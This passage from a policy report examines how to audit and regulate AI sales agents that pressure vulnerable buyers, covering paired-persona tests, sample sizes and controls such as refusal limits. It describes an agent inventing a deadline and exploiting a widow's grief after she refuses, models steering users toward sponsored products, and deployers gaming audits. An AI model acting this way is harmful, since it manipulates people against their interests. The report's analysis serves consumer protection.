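In a sweep, several authorities check many sellers at the same time. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that authorities from 25 countries checked 314 online traders during Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. About 18% used pressure selling, and more than half of those cases were misleading. Its examples are countdown timers and claims that a product is running out, which an official can see by opening the page. The same method would miss pressure that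 an AI agent applies only at turn 8 of a conversation.

Sweeps take few resources for the number of businesses they reach. According to Mondaq's *Moving at pace*, the CMA reviewed 400 businesses in 19 sectors in 14 months. After a sweep of companies that publish reviews, the CMA sent advisory letters to 54 of them, and Cochrane says 90% of the businesses the CMA contacted improved their policies. Letters to deployers of AI sales agents could work too, since a deployer can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon.

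EU law lets national authorities make test purchases, in which an investigator poses as a customer under a false identity. The investigator can easily test a deadline by coming back the next day to see whether the price is the same. Testing the message in turn 8 is less conclusive, because one chat shows that the agent can send such a message but not how often it does. The company might also say that the investigator provoked the message, so the investigator should only state facts and decline, never ask to be persuaded.

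### An audit with simulated buyers

To measure how often an agent applies pressure, a regulator would need hundreds of test purchases, which software can make. Simulated buyers tend to be too agreeable, so scripts should set when they refuse. An auditor writes pairs of personas that are identical except that one mentions a vulnerability, such as a recent bereavement. Both refuse at the same point. Two people then read the rest of each chat and mark any in which the agent uses a pressure tactic.

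Suppose the agent does this in 10% of chats with ordinary personas and 15% of chats with vulnerable ones. The number of chats needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)²

This comes to 683, and a slightly different version of the formula gives 686, so about 685 is a reasonable target. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an agent that treated both groups alike would wrongly fail the audit about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would detect a true difference of this size about four times in five.

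With 685 chats per group, the auditor would expect about 69 marked chats among the ordinary personas and 103 among the vulnerable ones. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference between the groups would be between about 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The number of chats needed depends heavily on the size of the difference.

| Pressure on ordinary personas | Pressure on vulnerable personas | Chats needed in each group |
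|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% | 15% | about 685 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |

These figures treat every chat as independent. If the auditor reuses each persona, the results will cluster, because some personas draw more pressure than others. With 34 chats per persona and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the number of chats needed per group rises from 685 to about 1,140. Testing three vulnerabilities separately, such as bereavement, debt and old age, also requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the 685 to a little over 900 even without clustering.

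Even a small agency could do this. If each chat takes three minutes to read, 1,370 chats take about 69 hours, or 137 hours if two people read each one. The company might notice the traffic and block it, or the agent might behave better because the buyers seem artificial, so the auditor should spread the chats over several weeks and vary the wording.

### What the audit would prove in court

A statistically significant result would be good evidence that this version of the agent pushed the vulnerable personas harder. Because the personas in each pair differed only in what they disclosed, it would also suggest that the disclosure caused the difference. Such evidence is useful where the law depends on what a company could foresee or should have known.

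The audit would not prove that the agent had pressured any real customer, or that a real customer would have given in. It also would not prove that the messages were unlawful, because a reader's mark on a transcript is not a court's finding of undue influence. The dispute over awareness under the EU directive would remain unsettled. A regulator would therefore do best to use the audit to justify demanding real transcripts, and then base its case on those.

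A 5% significance level doesn't mean that the company is 95% likely to have broken the law, and it doesn't correspond to the civil standard of proof, which is usually "more likely than not". The company's expert would also ask how many comparisons the auditor tried before finding a significant one. The auditor could answer most of that objection by publishing the scripts and marking rules, or lodging them with a court, before the test.

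Another flaw in the design is that an agent that pressures 40% of both groups would pass, because the audit measures only the difference between the two rates. The regulator should report both rates as well as the difference.

### No public case so far

English-language news, law firm surveys and regulators' announcements up to early December 2026 contain no enforcement action, court ruling or regulator's test about pressure by an AI sales agent itself. These sources could easily omit a local court case or one reported only in another language.

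Hogan Lovells' June 2026 survey, *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection*, has a chapter on chatbots that manipulate consumers. It describes three Italian cases, against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI, over inadequate warnings that a chatbot may make things up. The companies settled the cases by promising changes.

Campaigners have come closer to addressing AI sales pressure on vulnerable buyers. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that three groups asked the FTC in January 2025 to investigate the companion app Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that the app's design leads vulnerable users into unhealthy attachments that can harm them financially. Encode, another of the groups, accuses Replika of exploiting people for their time, money and data. But the complaint isn't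 an enforcement action, and Replika sells companionship rather than other companies' products.

The private lawsuits mostly concern unwanted calls. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas against law firms accused of using AI calls to find clients. *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) describes a Massachusetts man who says a dealer kept calling to ask if he would sell it his car. Repeated calls are a form of pressure, but this dealer wanted to buy, and the man says the messages were recordings.

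Public authorities have been working on other AI problems. California has sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and Arizona has brought a similar case. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre says the 2026 sweep by an international network of consumer agencies looked at influencers and AI-generated content. In the UK, the CMA and three other regulators wrote to ministers in November about personal AI agents, which act for buyers.

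The lack of public cases is weak evidence that AI sales agents rarely pressure vulnerable buyers, because regulators would probably not have found the harm by now even if it were common. If the harm is initially judged equally likely to be common or rare, and there would be a 20% chance of a public case by now if it were common and no chance if it were rare, then seeing no case lowers the probability that it is common only from 50% to about 44%. The 20% is a guess, but a much higher figure is hard to defend because such cases are hard to find and prove.

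An audit that found no difference would be more informative. If the same person initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular agent pressures vulnerable buyers 5 percentage points more often than other buyers, a negative result from the 685-chat design should lower that to about 17%.

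## What deployers could be required to build

Consumer law mostly prohibits results, such as a false deadline or the exploitation of someone's grief, and leaves companies to work out how to avoid them. Call centres rely on training and supervisors, but a deployer needs controls in the software because no supervisor is watching when an AI sales agent sends a message like the one in turn 8. The table lists seven possible controls and how far existing or proposed rules support each one.

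| Control | Required now | Recommended by a regulator | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check claims about price and stock | The claims must be true (EU, UK, US) | CMA: keep offers genuine and test the agent | None |
| Stop selling after a refusal | No fixed limit, though persistent selling can be unlawful | None | DFA: a ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision |
| Keep grief, fear and confusion out of the sales pitch | Exploiting a vulnerability counts against the seller in the EU and UK | FCA: financial firms should respond to signs of vulnerability | A wider EU ban, in the DFA's impact assessment but not in Article 12 |
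| Offer a human | EU: another contact channel, and a person on request for some financial services | CMA: staff who review chats | DFA: access to human customer service |
| Delay costly contracts or confirm them twice | EU and UK: usually 14 days to withdraw after buying online | None | DFA: confirmation, but only for software that buys for the consumer |
| Store transcripts | No general duty | CMA: regular review of exchanges, which needs records | EDRi's request for design logs |
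| Test with vulnerable personas | No general duty | CMA: testing before launch, but not specifically with such personas | EDRi's request for fairness tests |

### Checking claims about price and stock

With this control, an AI sales agent may mention an end date or a stock level only if the company's database has just returned one. A filter blocks any other message suggesting that time or supply is short. The warranty company's price list has no end date, so the filter would block the false claim at turn 6 before the widow saw it.

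The easiest way to evade the check is to set a real deadline that serves no purpose. The company could end the $89 price at midnight and restore it at nine the next morning, and every claim would pass. A rule could prevent this by accepting a deadline as genuine only if the offer then stays unavailable for, say, 30 days. Vague hints, such as "prices do tend to go up", are harder to catch. Ordinary buyers lose very little from the check, though an overcautious filter will sometimes block a true statement that a discount ends tonight.

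### Stopping after a refusal

A second, smaller model can label each customer message as a question, a refusal, a request for time or something else. After one refusal, the agent could offer one new fact, such as the price of a cheaper plan. After a second refusal, or as soon as the buyer asks for time to consult someone, the agent would stop selling and only answer questions unless the buyer reopened the subject.

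The EU may soon require something like this. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the DFA's ten blacklisted dark patterns include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. That entry fits turns 8 and 10 better than the others reported so far. A court would have to decide whether two attempts count as repeated, and whether wanting to ask a son at the weekend counts as a decision.

A company could evade the limit by defining refusal so narrowly that "let me think about it" doesn't qualify. It could also continue the pitch by email the next morning, so the limit should apply to the buyer across channels for a few months. The company would have to store the fact that she refused, which is much less sensitive than her reasons.

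Some buyers say no as a bargaining move and would miss a better offer if the agent stopped there. Letting the agent mention one alternative makes this less likely, and buyers who want to keep haggling can say so.

### Keeping grief and fear out of the sales pitch

This control needs two filters, one for the customer's messages and one for the sales model's replies. The first passes on only facts relevant to the product. For example, it would keep the fact that a customer has an old furnace but remove the fact that her husband has died. The second blocks any reply that uses her grief, fear or confusion as a reason to buy.

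The consulting firm KPMG recommends several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. Two filters that each miss one bad message in ten would together miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes were independent. Two language models with similar training probably make similar mistakes.

The company could get around a ban on using *inferred* fear by sending turn 8 to every customer. Asking everyone what they would do if the heat failed tonight requires no inference, but it would still frighten the most anxious customers. The outgoing filter therefore also needs a rule about content, such as no appeals to fear after a refusal, whoever the buyer is. According to KPMG, a joint paper by the CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes similar tactics, including shaming people into a choice and presenting the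 risks of a choice in a way that makes them harder to assess.

An agent that learns from its sales could also respond to less obvious cues than a mention of death, such as slow replies at three in the morning, which a filter for words about grief would miss.

The filters have greater drawbacks than the price check, because some products exist to deal with a fear or a loss. A man who is afraid of falling on the stairs wants the stairlift company's agent to know that. The filters should let an agent use such information to judge whether a product is suitable, but not to overcome a refusal. A sales model that never receives a buyer's bad news may also seem cold, so the platform would need to add a short condolence.

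### A person to talk to and time to think

Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* explains that an AI chatbot can't be a company's only contact channel in the EU. That rule is weaker than a right to switch from the chatbot to a person, which so far exists only for some financial services. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported in July 2026 that new EU rules would soon give shoppers this right.

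A transfer control would give the buyer a button to reach a person, and would also offer a transfer whenever she seemed confused. The company could defeat its purpose by making her wait 50 minutes or by transferring her to a salesperson on commission who has just read about her fear of being alone. The person who takes over should earn nothing from the sale.

Transfers to staff cost money, which buyers eventually pay through higher prices. If an AI conversation costs 1.8% as much as one with staff, as in Tannenbaum's experiment, and 5% of customers then transfer to a person, the average cost nearly quadruples but is still only 6.8% of the cost of a staffed conversation.

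For a costly contract, a company could wait 24 hours before activating the payment link, or ask the buyer to confirm the next day. The EU and the UK already allow most online buyers 14 days to withdraw, and since June 2026 EU law has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. In the United States, the FTC's three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at home but not purchases made entirely online.

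A delay before the sale protects passive people better than a right to withdraw after it. Someone who is tired, or embarrassed about having given in, is likely to do nothing. If the widow does nothing during a 14-day withdrawal period, she keeps the warranty, whereas if she does nothing during a delay, she never buys it.

Deployers could be required to have buyers confirm large purchases a second time after a one-day delay. The threshold should be based on the total price, because a $500 threshold applied to monthly payments would miss a warranty advertised at $89 a month. The agent must also not contact the buyer during the delay, or the company could use the day to send reminders. A second confirmation immediately after the first is weak protection, since a buyer who has just given in will probably click again.

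Delays inconvenience people who have already decided, and some purchases can't wait, such as travel insurance bought at the airport. A one-day delay matters much less for a five-year warranty, particularly one with a waiting period.

### Records and tests

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of UK regulators, warns that companies using agents they can't explain may breach consumer, contract and data protection law. A transcript explains only part of what happened. A useful record also includes the versions of the model and its instructions, the results from the price database, and any messages the filters blocked, which show what the agent would have said without the filters.

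A company could keep complete records of its chats but pressure customers in calls it doesn't record. It could also delete the conversations in which a customer refused and then paid. Sending every buyer a copy of their conversations would make deletion harder to hide and would let a relative, such as a widow's son, read what was said. Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, because the company would hold details such as a widow's account of her bereavement for years. Sales staff and training systems should have no access to them.

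A deployer can run the paired-persona audit before release, without waiting for a regulator. In *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*, the law firm RPC advises companies to run consumer tests that pay special attention to minors and vulnerable users. KPMG suggests testing agents over extended interactions. A test of single replies would miss turn 8, because it follows a refusal.

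A deployer could cheat by adjusting the agent until it passes with the test personas, or by testing one version and releasing another. Testing every update with new personas would make both harder. Testing places almost no burden on buyers, although it may delay improvements they would have liked.

### The warranty conversation with the controls in place

| Turn | Original conversation | With the controls | Control responsible |
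|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent gives the cover, price, term and total | It adds any right to cancel and any waiting period | Checked facts |
| 4 | It offers condolences and praises her strength | It offers brief condolences and a person to talk to, with no praise | Filter on grief; transfer |
| 6 | It confirms the cover and invents a deadline | It confirms the cover in one sentence and offers the answer in writing | Price check |
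| 8 | It asks what she would do if the heat failed tonight | It says the price has no end date, sends a summary she can show her son, and stops selling | Limit after refusal |
| 9–10 | She refuses again, and the agent presses her until she pays | These turns don't happen | Limit after refusal |

Turns 1, 3, 5 and 7 are hers and stay the same. If she and her son decide at the weekend to buy the warranty, the company asks her to confirm the next day. The company may well lose the sale instead, and she may regret that if the furnace fails in January.

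The price check, which has the firmest legal basis, would remove the deadline from turns 6 and 10 but leave turn 8 unchanged. The limit after refusal would remove turn 8 even if every other control failed, and it doesn't require knowing that the customer is 79 or a widow.

### Protecting vulnerable buyers without profiling them

Most other ways of taking special care with a vulnerable buyer require the company to know that she is vulnerable, and it could use the same information to exploit her. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), written before the Commission published its proposal, argues that a broad legal concept of vulnerability could push companies to keep collecting or inferring sensitive data, such as details of people's health, finances and psychological traits. CIPL would rather have the law define and ban unfair conduct. CIPL is a think tank whose corporate members have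 an interest in fewer new duties, but its argument is sound.

The Commission's evaluation found that 37% of consumers had the impression that a company had used knowledge of their vulnerabilities for commercial purposes. CIPL is right to stress the word "impression", because most consumers have no way to check whether a company has done this.

The DFA's rules on advertising and prices don't require extra data, but the proposal leaves open how an agent should treat a woman who has just said her husband died. The agent could protect everyone by default, look for signs of vulnerability during the conversation without storing them, or wait for buyers to ask for protection.

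In this invented example, 500 of a company's 10,000 customers are vulnerable in a way that affects the sale. A detector correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If customers instead have to ask for protection, 10% of the vulnerable ones and 1% of the others ask.

| Approach | Vulnerable buyers protected | Vulnerable buyers missed | Other buyers who face the same controls |
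|---|---|---|---|
| Protect everyone by default | 500 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Detect signs during the chat | 400 | 100 | 950 |
| Protect on request | 50 | 450 | 95 |

Protecting every buyer by default requires no sensitive data and misses nobody, but it also burdens everyone. The burden is small for a ban on false deadlines and large for a week's delay. The Commission considered a similar approach to addictive design that would have turned off attention-maximising features for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumer experience. Yet among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features off until people chose them, though this group doesn't represent consumers in general.

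Slowing down only for customers flagged as vulnerable bothers fewer people than slowing down for everyone. But in this example, only about 30% of the 1,350 flagged customers are actually vulnerable, so the agent would often slow down for people who just type poorly. It would also miss 100 vulnerable customers.

Even if the agent doesn't store the result, it still has to process the information, and EU data protection law restricts the processing of health data however briefly a company holds it. CIPL notes that the EU Court of Justice has extended this protection to sensitive characteristics that a company could infer. If the agent inferred from the widow's repeated question that her memory was failing, that inference could count as health data. The company might then need her explicit consent, but asking a confused customer to consent to a check for confusion would do little to protect her.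 If a voice agent detects emotions from a customer's voice, the EU's AI Act also treats this as emotion recognition and requires the deployer to tell the customer.

Deleting the flag doesn't delete the evidence the detector used, because the stored transcript also contains it. But it does prevent a wrong guess from affecting later conversations. KPMG reports that the ICO warns that an inaccurate entry in an agent's memory can influence many later decisions. If a woman had only mislaid her glasses but was recorded as "confused", that record could affect every future conversation with her.

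A setting that lets buyers ask for protection from sales pressure respects their judgement and suits people who know their own weak points. British energy suppliers already keep registers of customers who have asked for extra help. But a recently bereaved woman may not think of herself as vulnerable, and she would have to find the setting before the agent began selling. A list of people who have asked for this protection would also be useful to a fraudster.

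The best arrangement probably combines the three. Every buyer should get the price check, the limit after refusal and the ban on appeals to fear, because these place little burden on honest sellers and ordinary buyers. Detection could trigger only harmless changes, such as plainer language or an offer to speak to a person, so that a mistake does no damage. Customers could request the most intrusive protections, such as a week's delay or a message to a trusted relative. Personas would let the company test all of this without collecting data on real bereavements.

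Default rules can't protect everyone, though. A frightened buyer who never refuses would not trigger the limit, and she might agree to an unsuitable contract at turn 4 after hearing only true statements.

### A duty of loyalty

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, propose holding AI agents to the duties of human fiduciaries, such as lawyers and financial advisers, who must put their clients first and avoid conflicts of interest. In their example, an agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, not the one that pays the agent's developer the largest commission.

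Owens and Law, of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, cite a University of Washington and Princeton study of AI models. In most cases, the models nudged users towards more expensive sponsored products, sometimes at twice the price of an identical alternative. Models also recommended sponsored payday loans.

The obvious objection is that a seller's agent openly works for the seller. Owens and Law accept this when they discuss Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, whose users spend roughly 35% more than other shoppers, according to the company's chief executive. (That gap may partly reflect who uses Sparky, since people with long shopping lists have more reason to ask for help.)

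No company would deploy a fully loyal warranty agent. A warranty company usually survives only if its customers pay more on average than they get back in repairs, so a loyal agent would have to advise many of them to save their money instead. Human intermediaries don't always meet the standard that Owens and Law describe either. They say that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller, but many US states allow it if both sides consent.

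The duty makes more sense for an agent that presents itself as the buyer's adviser. Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), published by the think tank CERRE, says that an agent run by a merchant may have an incentive to covertly steer people towards the merchant's own products. It argues that rules should distinguish between agents embedded in a marketplace, independent agents and agents built into an operating system. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave Busch support or input, and all three have a stake in how rules make those distinctions.

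A buyer can't always tell from the label which kind of agent she is using. If a warranty company calls its software a "home protection adviser", a customer might reasonably expect advice. A court could hold the company to that role and require it to give her honest advice about whether to buy at all.

For openly commercial agents, legislators could adopt a narrower duty that bars a company from inviting people to confide in its software and then using what they say against them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed something similar for online companies in 2016, called "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to their shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. That conflict is a serious problem for a general duty to put users first, but less of one for a specific ban. The narrower duty would have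 prevented turn 8 and still let the company sell the warranty on its merits.

Owens and Law also anticipate the objection that AI is too complex for such duties. They argue that if companies can't ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them.

### Dividing the work between deployer and vendor

A small warranty company can write instructions and connect a price database, but it can't examine the model or easily run 1,370 test chats after every update. Its vendor can spread the cost across many such companies, so it makes sense for the vendor to build and test the filters, the refusal limit and the record-keeping. The deployer would supply accurate data, set the sales target, employ the people who take over chats, and read a sample of transcripts. The vendor should turn the controls on by default, and the record should show who turned any of them off.

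A deployer can't leave all of this to its supplier. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't check that its supplier has trained the agent properly. Bristows adds that deployers should talk to their suppliers about the updates an agent needs to stay within the law.

Legislators could share the burden between deployers and vendors by adapting the DFA's rules on influencers. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 11(6) would require companies to ensure, by contract or other appropriate means, that the influencers they use comply. A similar article on AI sales agents would lead deployers to demand controls from their vendors. The contract could also make the vendor's fee depend on sales net of cancellations.

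Contracts work less well when the vendor is much larger than the deployer. The DRCF warns that users of AI agents may become locked in to one vendor, and a company that can't switch has little power to demand contract terms. Legislators would therefore need to place some duties on vendors directly. The US cases against suppliers concern only false claims, so they don't establish these duties.

### What AI developers' usage policies prohibit

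The companies that develop the underlying models also set rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans fraud, scams and other deceptive actions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how the model itself should behave. Under it, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, whatever the deployer's instructions. The examples include false urgency and exploiting emotions, which describe turns 6 and 8 almost exactly.

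Under such rules, people could still disagree about what counts as against a user's interests. In the e-book experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions to promote sponsored books. Nudging someone towards a $7 thriller may do them no harm, but a warranty company would also say it does no harm by nudging a widow with an old furnace towards a warranty.

Enforcement is the larger problem. The policies are terms between the developer and its deployers, so the widow can't sue under them. A developer can suspend a deployer's account, but automated monitoring may not catch the abuse, because a polite chat about a real warranty doesn't look like fraud. A deployer could also switch to a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. The policies may still matter in court, because a deployer that has agreed in writing not to exploit people's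 vulnerabilities would struggle to claim it had never considered the risk.
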